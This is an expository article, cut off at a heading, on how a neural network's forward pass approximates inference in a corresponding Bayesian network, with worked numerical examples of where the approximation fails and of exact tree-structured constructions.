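# Feed-Forward Neural Networks as Approximate Bayesian Networks, and What Their Hidden Units Mean

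## Neural networks, Bayesian networks and approximate inference

A feed-forward neural network is a function made of many small calculations, called units, that pass numbers from input to output and never loop back. A Bayesian network is a probability distribution over several variables, together with a diagram whose arrows also never loop back. People train neural networks on examples, to label images or predict text, and often cannot tell how the trained network reaches its answers. Bayesian networks were developed largely in expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as probabilities, and every node in these networks had a clear meaning from the start.

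However, the diagrams match, and for some kinds of unit the formula at each node matches too. In *A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Schlesinger (2017) showed that a feed-forward network carries out an approximate calculation in a corresponding Bayesian network, which has the same graph and weights but a random variable in place of each unit. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) applies a related reading to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. These readings are attractive because neural networks are hard to interpret, and a variable in a probability model at least has a definition.

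### Units, layers and the forward pass

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and f is the activation function. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Three activation functions come up repeatedly:

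- the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), whose output lies between 0 and 1
- the hyperbolic tangent or tanh, (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ), whose output lies between −1 and 1
- the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, t), which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones alone

Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, and both its inputs equal 1. The total is 0.5. A sigmoid unit then has an activation of about 0.62, a tanh unit about 0.46, and a ReLU unit 0.5.

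Units usually sit in layers. Those in the first hidden layer read the input, those in the next layer read the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write the calculation for a whole layer l in one line:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾,  x⁽ˡ⁾ = f(h⁽ˡ⁾)

The matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the layer's weights, and x⁽⁰⁾ is the input. The forward pass computes the activations of each layer in order. It takes little computation, since each weight in a fully connected network is used in one multiplication, and it is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations.

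A hidden unit is any unit between the input and the output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the target outputs in a set of examples. These examples usually don't include target values for the hidden units, so what a hidden unit means is an open question.

### Bayesian networks and latent variables

In a Bayesian network each node is a random variable, and each arrow runs from a parent to a child. Every variable has a probability distribution given the values of its parents, and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete set of values:

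P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

Take three yes-or-no variables: Exposure (a person has spent time with someone who has flu), Infection (the person has caught it) and Fever. Arrows run from Exposure to Infection and from Infection to Fever, so

P(Exposure, Infection, Fever) = P(Exposure) · P(Infection | Exposure) · P(Fever | Infection)

There is no arrow from Exposure to Fever because we assume that, once we know whether the person has the infection, learning about the exposure gives no more information about the fever.

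Now suppose that nobody tests for the infection. Infection is then a latent variable: it belongs to the model but never appears in the data. Let an exposed person have a 30% chance of infection, and let fever follow in 80% of infected people and 5% of the others. To predict fever in an exposed person, we add up the two ways it could happen:

P(Fever | Exposure) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

Marginalising means summing over the possible values of a variable to remove it from the result. If the exposed person turns out to have a fever, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of infection of 0.24/0.275, or about 87%. Before anyone took the person's temperature, the probability was 30%. Both are valid probabilities of the same latent variable, and they differ because they are based on different observations. Inference means calculating the probabilities of some variables from the observed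 values of others.

The arrows in this example follow cause and effect, but they do not have to. Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, treats arrows as a way to express probabilities and gives medical diagnosis as an example. The arrows can run from diseases to symptoms, which is the causal direction, or from symptoms through hidden units to diseases, which suits a program built for diagnosis.

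A Markov network does without arrows altogether. It attaches a non-negative weight to each combination of values that a group of neighbouring variables can take, and it multiplies these weights together. The products do not generally add up to 1, so the definition includes a division by their total, Z:

P(v) = (1/Z) ∏ₖ φₖ(v)

Each φₖ depends only on its own group of variables. A Bayesian network is the special case in which every φₖ is the conditional probability of a variable given its parents, so Z equals 1 (*Tensor Logic*, 2025). This avoids having to compute Z, which for a large Markov network can mean adding up an impractically large number of terms.

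### Why exact inference is expensive

The flu calculation had two terms because it had one latent variable with two values. Two such variables give four combinations, ten give 1,024, and n give 2ⁿ. A neural network with 300 hidden units is very small by current standards, but 300 binary latent variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Sometimes the sum can be broken into smaller ones. In a long chain, where each variable has one parent, we can remove the variables one at a time and only ever handle small tables. Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, note that exact algorithms are efficient for chains and trees but become too slow when nodes have many parents. The general measure of this difficulty is treewidth, which is roughly how far a graph is from being a tree. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) states that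 the computation needed for exact inference is exponential in the treewidth, and identifies nodes with many parents as the critical case. A fully connected neural network treated as a Bayesian network has this problem, because every unit in one layer is a parent of every unit in the next.

A better algorithm is unlikely to make inference fast for all Bayesian networks. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* cites the two standard results, Cooper's 1990 work on exact inference and Dagum and Luby's 1993 proof that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

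These results cover every possible pattern of observations, but inference is much easier when the observed variables are exactly the ones with no incoming arrows, as a neural network's inputs are. As Neal explains, a computer can then draw a random value for each remaining variable in turn, parents before children, and produce a fair sample of the whole network in one sweep. Ten thousand sweeps are enough to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no output to within about one percentage point 95% of the time. Reasoning back from an observed output to the hidden variables remains hard, because a sweep from the inputs doesn't take that output into account.

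### One sigmoid unit is a logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each piece of evidence by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid function to get a probability:

P(z = 1 | x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The right-hand side is the formula for a sigmoid unit, and the match extends to training. In *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023) recall that training one such unit by gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalizes poor predicted probabilities, is identical to training a logistic regression.

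A neural network sends the 0.62 from the earlier example directly to the next layer. We can instead treat 0.62 as the probability that a binary variable z equals 1, draw a value for z, and send on that value. If every node does this, the result is a Bayesian network whose conditional distributions are all logistic regressions. Neal introduced such models as sigmoid belief networks ("belief network" is an older term for a Bayesian network). Any sigmoid neural network therefore has a corresponding sigmoid Bayesian network with the same graph and weights. The match is not quite exact, because a full Bayesian network also needs a distribution over its inputs, which a neural network lacks. Schlesinger avoids needing one by defining the probabilities of the other variables given the inputs.

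For a tanh unit, Schlesinger uses a variable with the values −1 and +1 and makes the probability of each value z proportional to exp(z·t), where t is the unit's weighted total. The average of that variable is exactly tanh(t). A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so it cannot be a probability. For ReLUs, Schlesinger uses a 2010 result from Nair and Hinton, who represented a ReLU as a sum of many sigmoid units with different biases.

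### Where the two networks part company

The two readings agree only when there are no hidden units, in which case the output of the neural network is the probability in the Bayesian network. Neal noted in 1992 that, for a given input, each hidden unit of an ordinary neural network has one definite activation, whereas the hidden units of a belief network can take many different patterns of 0s and 1s, each with its own probability.

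A network with a single hidden unit shows the difference. Let the hidden activation be 0.5, and let the output unit be a sigmoid with a weight of 4 and a bias of −4. The forward pass computes σ(4 × 0.5 − 4) = σ(−2), or about 0.12. In the Bayesian network with the same graph, weights and input, the hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The probability of a positive output is σ(−4), about 0.02, when the hidden variable is 0, and σ(0), or 0.5, when it is 1. The average is about 0.26, more than twice the result of the forward pass. The results differ because the forward pass uses the hidden variable's average value in place of its actual values. This step is mean-value substitution, and the size of the error it causes depends on the weights.

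The Bayesian network also represents more than the neural network's forward pass does. It assigns a probability to every joint setting of its variables, so it can express a diagnosis in which, to use Neal's example, the patient has either disease A or disease B but probably not both. It also defines the probability of a hidden variable given both the input and the output, even if finding that probability takes a lot of computation. The forward pass produces only one list of numbers for each input. Anyone who wants to apply the meanings of the Bayesian network's variables to the neural network's units has to explain how those numbers relate to the joint distribution.

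### Three meanings of "mean field"

Papers on this subject often call mean-value substitution a "mean field" approximation, which can confuse newcomers because the neural network literature uses the phrase for at least two other things. The term comes from the physics of magnets, where each atom in a crystal is subject to a fluctuating magnetic field from its neighbours. Saul and colleagues explain that physicists replaced this field with its mean value, which works very well in some models and poorly in others. Mean-value substitution likewise replaces random hidden values with their averages, and this is the sense of "mean field" that matters for reading a forward pass as inference. Saul and colleagues go further and fit a whole distribution of independent variables to the posterior, a method called variational mean field.

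A different usage belongs to Bayesian neural networks, which, despite the name, are not Bayesian networks in the sense defined above. In a Bayesian neural network the uncertain quantities are the weights, because a limited amount of data leaves many settings of the weights plausible. In the mean-field version, as Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, set it out, each weight θⱼ gets its own bell curve, independent of all the others:

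q(θ) = ∏ⱼ N(θⱼ; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

Here μⱼ and σⱼ² are the mean and variance of the weight θⱼ. This approximation makes the calculation manageable but ignores any correlation between weights. The hidden units need not be random themselves, because an ordinary forward pass determines every activation once the weights are fixed.

Other theories deal with very wide networks, and *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) is one of the early papers. As the number of units in a layer grows towards infinity, one can follow the distribution of their weights during training instead of tracking each unit, much as a physicist describes a gas without following each molecule. Huang and Deng review this work, which is mainly about how networks learn. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (2026) notes that actual training never reaches the infinite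 limit and examines how far a finite network deviates from it.

A single paper can mix these usages. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that starts with Gaussian distributions over the weights, then carries a mean and a variance for every activation through the layers. The method treats the activations as independent to simplify the calculations, and the paper calls that assumption a mean-field approximation too.

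### What a unit is, and whether anyone can understand it

Infection was easy to understand in the flu example because somebody chose and named the variable before looking for the numbers. In a trained network, the weights come from training, and if each hidden unit corresponds to a random variable, that variable has a formula but no name. Neal warned that the units in his networks would not necessarily represent "propositions that would be meaningful in human terms".

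That leaves two questions, which people who write about interpretation sometimes confuse. The first is which variable a hidden unit stands for in the probability model, and whether its activation is that variable's exact probability, an approximation to it, or an average of some other kind. Definitions and proofs answer this question, and the answer is the same whether or not the network has learned anything sensible. The second is whether a person can understand the variable, which means naming something in the world that it tracks and checking that it does. Deriving results from the weights alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the network learned and on the data it learned from.

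## How a forward pass approximates a Bayesian network

Schlesinger's derivation assigns a random variable to every hidden unit. In the first hidden layer, a unit's activation equals its variable's average for the given input, but in later layers it only approximates that average. The error can be negligible, or it can turn a probability of 0.56 into 0.88, depending on the weights and on how uncertain the earlier variables are.

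### A unit's output as an average

Schlesinger treats a unit's output as an average, or expectation, written E, rather than as a probability, for two reasons. First, a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Sigmoid outputs do, but tanh units can output negative numbers and ReLUs can output numbers above 1. Second, the next layer multiplies the output by a weight, which might be 7. Seven times the average of a variable is the average of seven times that variable, whereas seven times a probability has no such interpretation.

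For a sigmoid unit with weighted total t, the variable z is 0 or 1, so its average is the same number as the probability of a 1:

E[z] = 1 × σ(t) + 0 × (1 − σ(t)) = σ(t)

For a tanh unit, whose variable z is −1 or +1, the average is tanh(t), which differs from the probability that z is +1. An activation of 0.3, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.65. As Schlesinger notes in an appendix, a pair of outcomes such as "infected" and "not infected" has no average until someone assigns a number to each. This choice is a convention, and we need to know it to convert an activation back into a probability.

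ReLUs take more work. Schlesinger borrows a construction from Nair and Hinton's *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010), which replaces one binary unit with an endless stack of copies. All the copies have the same weights, but their biases go down in steps: 0.5 below the original, then 1.5 below, then 2.5, and so on. The average number of copies that are on is

σ(t − 0.5) + σ(t − 1.5) + σ(t − 2.5) + … ≈ log(1 + eᵗ)

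The right-hand side is the softplus function, a smoothed ReLU. At t = 3 it equals 3.05, close to the ReLU's 3, but at t = 0 it equals 0.69, while the ReLU gives 0. On this reading, an activation of 3 means that an average of about three copies in the stack are on. To relate a ReLU network to a Bayesian network, we therefore need an extra approximation first, replacing each ReLU with a sum of sigmoids. In Schlesinger's image classifier, this replacement lowered test accuracy by about three percentage points.

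### Replacing the sum with a single evaluation

Take a network with one hidden layer, and let x stand for the inputs, z for all the hidden variables and y for the outputs. To get the probability of an output, the Bayesian network sums over every pattern of hidden values:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) p(z | x)

This is a weighted average of the probabilities p(y | z), one for each pattern z, and there are too many patterns to list. Schlesinger replaces the average of the function with the function of the average:

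p(y | x) ≈ p(y | z̄), where z̄ = Σ_z z · p(z | x)

The list z̄ contains one average per hidden unit. Each hidden variable has only the inputs as parents, so the hidden variables are independent of each other once we know the inputs x. We can therefore work out each average separately, and each one equals the activation of its unit. The forward pass feeds those activations into the output layer.

Everything up to z̄ is exact. The error comes from the "≈", where the averages go into the next layer as if they were values of the variables, though they usually aren't possible values. If z can only be 0 or 1, then 0.5 describes no state of the Bayesian network, and p(y | z = 0.5) has a value only because σ(wz + b) is defined for any number.

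With more hidden layers, Schlesinger repeats the step. After the first substitution, z̄₁ acts as the observed input to a network with one layer fewer. Its first layer then gives z̄₂, and so on up to layer L:

p(y | x) ≈ p(y | z̄_L(z̄_{L−1}(… z̄₁(x) …)))

From the second layer on, the numbers inside the brackets are themselves approximations. Li and colleagues describe the procedure in the same way and agree that the activations in stacked hidden layers do not match the Bayesian network's probabilities. (They went on to build a different, infinitely large model in which they do match.)

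*Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta, 2018) shows the error entering at the sigmoid function, as expected. The paper tested LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with sigmoid units that were random 0/1 variables, and estimated each unit's true average from 1,000 random passes. In the first hidden layer, the forward pass was off by 0.02 standard deviations, about the sampling error expected from 1,000 passes. The weighted totals going into the next layer were also off by 0.02, since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. After the sigmoid, the error rose to 0.13.

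### A network with one hidden variable

The smallest example has one hidden variable z, which is 1 with probability 0.5, and one output y, which is 1 with probability σ(wz + b). The exact probability that y is 1 is the average of σ(b) and σ(w + b). The forward pass approximates this as σ(0.5w + b).

| Weight w | Bias b | P(y = 1) when z = 0 | P(y = 1) when z = 1 | Exact P(y = 1) | Forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
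| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.646 | 0.548 | 0.550 |
| 8 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.998 | 0.558 | 0.881 |

The exact answers in the two rows are almost the same, but the forward pass is nearly right for w = 0.8 and badly wrong for w = 8 because σ is curved. With w = 8, the total is either −2 or 6, and the midpoint is 2. The sigmoid rises steeply around 0 and then flattens out, so its value at 2 is well above the average of its values at −2 and 6. With w = 0.8, the total is either −0.2 or 0.6. The sigmoid is almost straight over that short range, so its value at the midpoint is close to the average of its values at the two ends.

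A standard series expansion turns this into an estimate. If the total T has mean μ and variance Var(T), then

E[σ(T)] ≈ σ(μ) + ½ σ″(μ) Var(T)

where σ″ is the second derivative, which measures curvature. For w = 0.8 the variance is 0.16 and the correction comes to −0.0020, very close to the true difference of −0.0019. For w = 8 the variance is 16 and the correction is −0.64, twice the true difference, because no parabola follows the sigmoid over such a wide range. So the formula is only reliable when the error is small, but a large correction is still a useful warning.

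The second derivative is negative when μ is above 0 and positive when μ is below 0, so the correction pulls the answer towards 0.5. By this estimate, a forward pass is typically overconfident compared with its Bayesian network. This was true in the earlier example with a weight of 4 and a bias of −4, where the forward pass gave 0.12 and the exact answer was 0.26.

### What the forward pass averages instead

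The 0.881 is the normalised geometric mean of the unit's possible outputs. Baldi and Sadowski proved in *Understanding Dropout* that σ of the average total equals this mean. They were studying dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, but their theorem applies to any sigmoid unit whose total is random.

The Bayesian network averages the probabilities of y, while the forward pass averages the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and for a sigmoid unit they equal the weighted total. In the w = 8 example, the log-odds of y are −2 or 6. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881.

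Extreme probabilities count for much more in log-odds. Suppose we change the weight so that P(y = 1) when z = 1 rises from 0.998 to 0.9999. The exact answer rises by about 0.001, while the forward pass's answer rises from 0.88 to 0.97.

So an activation in the second hidden layer is exactly the average of the unit's log-odds over the random values in the Bayesian network's first hidden layer, converted into a probability. Activations in the third layer match this definition only approximately, because it requires the true averages of the second-layer units, and the forward pass uses their converted average log-odds instead.

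Baldi and Sadowski also estimated the difference between the two averages. If E and V are the mean and variance of the unit's possible outputs, their estimate is

V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V)

and they give 2E(1 − E)|1 − 2E| as a limit on its size. They concluded that the error is always small. That is too strong. For w = 8 and b = −2, the estimate comes to about 0.04 in size and the limit to 0.06, but the real difference is 0.32. Their derivation leaves out the higher-order terms of a series, and those terms are large when the possible outputs are as far apart as 0.119 and 0.998.

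### When the error is small

For a unit with independent 0/1 parents, the variance of the total is

Var(T) = Σᵢ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that parent i equals 1. A parent that is almost certainly 0 or almost certainly 1 adds very little, whatever its weight. If we raise the probability that z = 1 from 0.5 to 0.99 in the w = 8 example, the gap between the forward pass and the exact answer falls from 0.32 to about 0.01. A network with large weights can therefore still be close to its Bayesian network, provided that most of its hidden variables are nearly certain for a given input.

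But many parents with small weights can together produce a large variance. A thousand parents with weights of 0.1 and probabilities of 0.5 give a variance of 2.5, about sixteen times the variance in the w = 0.8 example.

Since the variance is easy to compute, Shekhovtosv and colleagues proposed passing it forward along with the mean. One of their formulas divides the average total by a factor that grows with the variance:

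P(y = 1) ≈ σ(μ/√(1 + 3Var(T)/π²))

In the w = 8 example, this gives 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary forward pass and 0.56 for the exact answer. It removes more than half of the error and still needs only one pass through the network.

### What the forward pass loses between units

A different kind of error affects outputs that depend on the same hidden variable. Let z again be 1 with probability 0.5, and give it two children, y₁ and y₂, each with a weight of 8 and a bias of −4. Each child is 1 with probability 0.982 when z = 1 and 0.018 when z = 0. The exact probability that both are 1 is

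0.5 × 0.982² + 0.5 × 0.018² = 0.482

The forward pass gives 0.5 for each child separately, and multiplying these gives a joint probability of 0.25. The value 0.5 is exactly right for each child because the totals −4 and 4 are symmetric around 0, so the effects of the curvature cancel. But learning that y₁ = 1 raises the probability that y₂ = 1 to 0.96 in the Bayesian network, while the forward pass leaves it at 0.5.

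Schlesinger points out that, whatever the weights, the outputs of a forward pass are independent of each other given the input, because every hidden activation is a fixed number. In the Bayesian network, the outputs can depend on each other. Schlesinger illustrates this with a network that separates horses from their background in photographs. When a user marks a few pixels as horse or background, the Bayesian network can update its probabilities for other pixels, including ones quite far from the marks. In the forward pass, each pixel's output depends only on the photograph, so the marks don't affect the other pixels.

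The same loss happens between hidden units, where it affects later layers. Shekhovtsov and colleagues give the example of a logical AND unit that should switch on when a picture contains both a car wheel and a car roof. They choose the weights so that its output is 0.95 when both parts are present and 0.05 when only one is, which takes weights of about 5.9 and a bias of about −8.8. If each part is present with probability 0.5, independently of the other, the exact probability that the unit is on is 0.26, but the forward pass gives 0.05. It gives the same result when one part is certainly present and the other certainly isn't, because the unit receives only the sum of the two averages, which is 1 in both cases.

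Now let the two children y₁ and y₂ from the previous example be the parts. They are present together with probability 0.482, and the exact output of the AND unit becomes 0.46. The three calculations for this small network are:

- 0.05 from the forward pass
- 0.26 if we average over the two parts properly but assume that they are independent
- 0.46 if we also take their shared parent into account

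Passing variances forward helps with the step from 0.05 to 0.26, but not with the step from 0.26 to 0.46 if the method treats the units in a layer as independent, as the method of Shekhovtsov and colleagues does.

They use the AND example to illustrate a conceptual flaw in a popular picture of neural networks, in which early units detect parts and later units combine them into wholes. Even if the early activations are the probabilities of a wheel and a roof, the AND unit's activation can be far from the probability that both are present. A person who correctly identified what the unit detects would still misread its activation by a factor of five or more.

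### The chain-graph version

Schlesinger's argument covers a fairly simple network. *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks* (Shen and Cremers, 2020) extends it to many of the components that people use in practice. A chain graph is a probability model that can have both arrows and undirected links. In the basic version, arrows run from earlier layers to later ones and no links connect units within a layer, so the chain graph is a Bayesian network. Undirected links can connect the output units to each other, for example so that neighbouring pixels tend to get the same label, but an ordinary forward pass cannot handle such a layer.

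Shen and Cremers start with the exact probability of a unit's value, which is the average of P(value | parents) over the random values of the parents. They then assume that this conditional probability is approximately a linear function of the parents' values. The average of a linear function equals the function of the average, so they can evaluate the conditional probability at the parents' average values, which gives the forward pass. They make the same assumption for the unit's average value.

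Linearity is a strong assumption. If it held exactly, correlations between the parents would no longer matter, because the average of a weighted sum does not depend on them, and both errors in the AND example would disappear. The forward pass would still not represent how the outputs depend on each other.

The activation function then follows from the type of random variable at each node:

| Random variable at the node | Activation function |
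|---|---|
| Two values, 0 and 1 | Sigmoid |
| Two values, −1 and +1 | Tanh |
| One of several labels, coded as a list with a single 1 | Softmax, which turns a list of totals into probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Bell curve centred on t with a standard deviation of about 1.78, negative values set to 0 | Softplus (approximately) |
| Bell curve centred on t with a standard deviation of tanh(t), ignoring the sign, negative values set to 0 | ReLU (approximately) |
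| The same, but with negative values multiplied by a small constant | Leaky ReLU (approximately) |

The ReLU row is more accurate than the stack of sigmoids. Its average stays within about 0.04 of a true ReLU for every t, whereas the softplus is off by 0.69 at t = 0. However, Shen and Cremers chose a standard deviation of tanh(t) to make the average closely match a ReLU, and nothing about ReLU networks suggests that their units should have that standard deviation.

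A weakness of this approach is that the forward pass depends only on averages, and many different random variables have the same average. A ReLU can represent a count of switched-on copies or a bell curve with its negative part cut off, and these have different variances. Bayesian networks built in these two ways would both closely match the same forward pass at each unit taken alone, but give different exact probabilities for the output. Someone therefore has to choose which distribution a ReLU represents. Sigmoid and tanh units don't require this choice if the variable is restricted to two given values, because the average then determines the whole distribution.

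### Residual blocks, recurrent layers and dropout

Many deep networks use residual blocks, which add the result of a small subnetwork to the block's own input, so that each block only has to compute a change. Shen and Cremers build the equivalent chain graph from a layer of variables and a duplicate of that layer. The duplicate has the same parents and the same weights as the original. Its values then pass through some further hidden variables, which feed into the original layer as additional parents. If m is the total that comes directly from the earlier layer, g is the activation function and r is the subnetwork, the layer's activation is

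g(m + r(g(m)))

This matches the "preactivation" residual block, which applies the activation function before the subnetwork's weights. Each block adds to a running total, m, and passes it to the next block. With sigmoid units, for example, the blocks adjust log-odds, and only g turns the result into an average. The older residual block applies the activation function after the addition. Shen and Cremers could represent it only by adding connections with hand-fixed weights, which they admit is somewhat artificial.

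Recurrent networks process sequences and feed their activations back into themselves, so their diagrams contain loops. Copying the network once for each time step removes the loops, and Shen and Cremers draw arrows from each copy to the next. If each hidden variable has every variable in its layer from the previous step as a parent, the result is a standard recurrent layer. If its only parent from the previous step is its own earlier value, the result is a newer design called an independently recurrent network.

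Dropout can be modeled by giving each unit an extra random variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and multiplying the unit's outgoing connections by it. During training, the network samples these variables. At test time, it replaces each one with its average, p, which explains why dropout multiplies the activations by a constant. That rule began as a heuristic, but in this model it is another case of mean-value substitution.

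The list also includes convolutions, average pooling and batch normalisation. It does not include attention, the operation in transformers that multiplies activations by one another, so the derivation does not apply directly to current language models.

### Do trained networks meet the condition?

Shen and Cremers call their linear approximation coarse and say that it is accurate only if the weights are much smaller than 1 or the units already operate in a nearly linear region. They suggest that this might help explain why weight decay (a penalty on large weights) is useful, why ReLUs work so well, and why tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can fool a network. Their experiments do not test these conjectures.

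They also did not measure whether trained networks meet the condition. There isn't much reason to expect that they do, because ordinary training optimizes the outputs of the forward pass without comparing them with the Bayesian network's exact probabilities. Li and colleagues add that the standard training gradient is inconsistent with the distribution this Bayesian network defines.

The LeNet measurements by Shekhovtsov and colleagues are the most direct evidence, and they suggest that a forward pass through sigmoid units approximates the Bayesian network poorly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 6.0 between the final class probabilities from the forward pass and those from the sampled Bayesian network. For a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was 3.46. If the divergence is taken in the direction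 that the paper uses elsewhere, guessing 10% for every class could never score worse than 2.3. Passing the variance forward cut the figures to 0.06 and 0.21, so most of the error came from ignoring the variance, and relatively little from correlations between units.

The forward pass approximates networks with dropout noise much better. In the same study, with a dropout rate of 0.2 and leaky ReLUs, its divergence was only 0.02 for LeNet and 0.05 for the CIFAR-10 network. Baldi and Sadowski ran 10,000 random passes through a digit classifier trained with dropout, which had four hidden layers of 1,200 units. The gap between the true average and the forward pass grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only in active units. *An empirical analysis of dropout* (2013) likewise found that the geometric mean was a suitable replacement for the ordinary average when classifying with such networks.

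But this applies to a different random model. Dropout switches units off at random and leaves the remaining activations as they are, and the network has learned to cope with that noise. Schlesinger's Bayesian network replaces every sigmoid activation with a 0 or a 1, so a network that is robust to dropout may not be robust to this change.

Each transformer layer contains a small feed-forward network with an activation function between two weight matrices. Without that function, the two matrices would collapse into one and the network would be linear, so mean-value substitution would be exact. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tests the usual assumption that removing the nonlinearity would ruin the model, and concludes that half the nonlinearity is unnecessary.

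Even if half of the nonlinearity is dispensable, the other half would still keep the network from meeting Shen and Cremers's condition. Also, a block that is nearly linear over the activations that occur in practice may be far from linear over the values that a Bayesian network would draw. If a unit's activation always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the next layer receives only values in that range, but the corresponding random variable is either 0 or 1.

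In a ReLU network, we can change the accuracy of the approximation without changing the function the network computes. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the forward pass gives the same output, because a ReLU with 100 times the input gives 100 times the output. In Shen and Cremers's model, though, the bell curve at that unit still has a standard deviation of at most 1, and the outgoing weights are now 100 times smaller, so typically much less noise reaches the next layer. The approximation improves even though some of the weights are now huge. We could make it as good as we like by rescaling units this way.

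I think sigmoid networks generally fail the condition unless their hidden variables are nearly certain, and ReLU networks can pass or fail depending on how much randomness one chooses to include. This is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured it in a large modern network.

### Hidden units with no randomness

If we keep rescaling the ReLUs, the noise eventually disappears and each hidden variable has only one possible value for a given input. This limiting case is older than the other derivations. In 1994 Buntine, in *Operations for Learning with Graphical Models*, represented feed-forward networks as Bayesian networks with deterministic nodes. The conditional distribution of a hidden unit is

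P(unit = u | inputs) = 1 if u = f(inputs), and 0 otherwise

where f is the unit's ordinary formula. In Buntine's example only the outputs are random. The network computes their means, and the observed outputs follow a bell curve around those means.

The forward pass is then exact, for any weights and any activation function, because a variable with one possible value equals its average. Schlesinger mentions the same construction and says it is not very useful, and Shen and Cremers call it degenerate.

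The drawback is that the hidden variables add nothing probabilistically. Buntine proved that deleting the deterministic nodes and drawing arrows directly from the inputs to the outputs gives an equivalent model of the remaining variables. In *Chain Graphs for Learning* (1995), Buntine does this to a small feed-forward network and remarks that it destroys "all the information conveyed by the original graph".

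In the flu example, seeing a fever raised the probability of infection from 30% to 87%. Observing a network's output cannot change our estimate of a deterministic hidden unit in this way, because once we know the input, we already know the unit's value.

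## Graphical models that match the forward pass exactly

Deterministic nodes make the forward pass exact by removing randomness from the hidden variables. Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) keep the randomness but replace the graph with an infinitely large tree, in which exact inference gives the same numbers as the forward pass. Coppola claims more broadly that each transformer layer carries out a standard inference algorithm, whatever its weights are.

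Neither model has one ordinary random variable per hidden unit, and this limits what an exact match can tell us about the units.

### Giving each child its own parents

Researchers often describe an approximation as exact inference in a simpler model. For example, they may delete edges from a graph until inference becomes fast, then study the graph that remains. Li and colleagues wanted to describe the forward pass this way. Its probabilities are wrong for the corresponding Bayesian network, so they wanted to find a network for which they are correct.

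Li and colleagues first remove shared parents, because children of the same hidden variable tend to vary together. They give each child its own copy of the parent and of all the parent's ancestors. The copies have the same weights as the original, so for a given input they all have the same probability of being 1. But the model draws their values separately, so one copy can be 1 while another is 0. Copies of an input always agree, because we observe the input. Repeating this through the layers leaves a separate tree for each output.

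The AND unit that detects a wheel and a roof shows the effect. When the two parts shared a parent, the exact probability that the unit was on was 0.46. The first step gives each part its own copy of that parent, which makes the parts independent and lowers the probability to 0.26. The forward pass gave 0.05, so the first step accounts for only part of the difference.

### Splitting each variable into L copies

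The second step replaces every non-output node with L copies, each with its own copies of all its ancestors, and divides every weight by L. A child that had one parent with a weight of 8 now has L parents, each with a weight of 8/L. The total bias stays the same, since we can treat it as the weight on an input that always equals 1.

Take the earlier example of a hidden variable that is 1 with probability 0.5 and an output with w = 8 and b = −2. The forward pass gave 0.881 and the Bayesian network 0.558. With L = 2, the output's total is −2, 2 or 6, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and averaging the three sigmoids gives 0.720. More copies bring the exact answer closer to the forward pass:

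| Copies L | Exact P(y = 1) | Probability that a given copy is 1, once we observe y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.558 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.653 |
| 4 | 0.771 | 0.575 |
| 100 | 0.874 | 0.502 |
| Limit | 0.881 | 0.500 |

The copies are independent, so their random variations increasingly cancel as L grows. The variance of the total is 16/L, which is 0.16 at L = 100. This matches the variance in the example with a weight of 0.8, where the forward pass was nearly right. For the AND unit, the second step lowers the probability from 0.26 to 0.05.

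The tree quickly becomes enormous. With three hidden layers of ten units and L = 100, each variable above the first hidden layer has 1,000 hidden parents, so the tree for a single output has a billion variables at the first hidden layer. Li and colleagues offer the tree as a precise description of the approximation and do not suggest building it.

### Why the probabilities match

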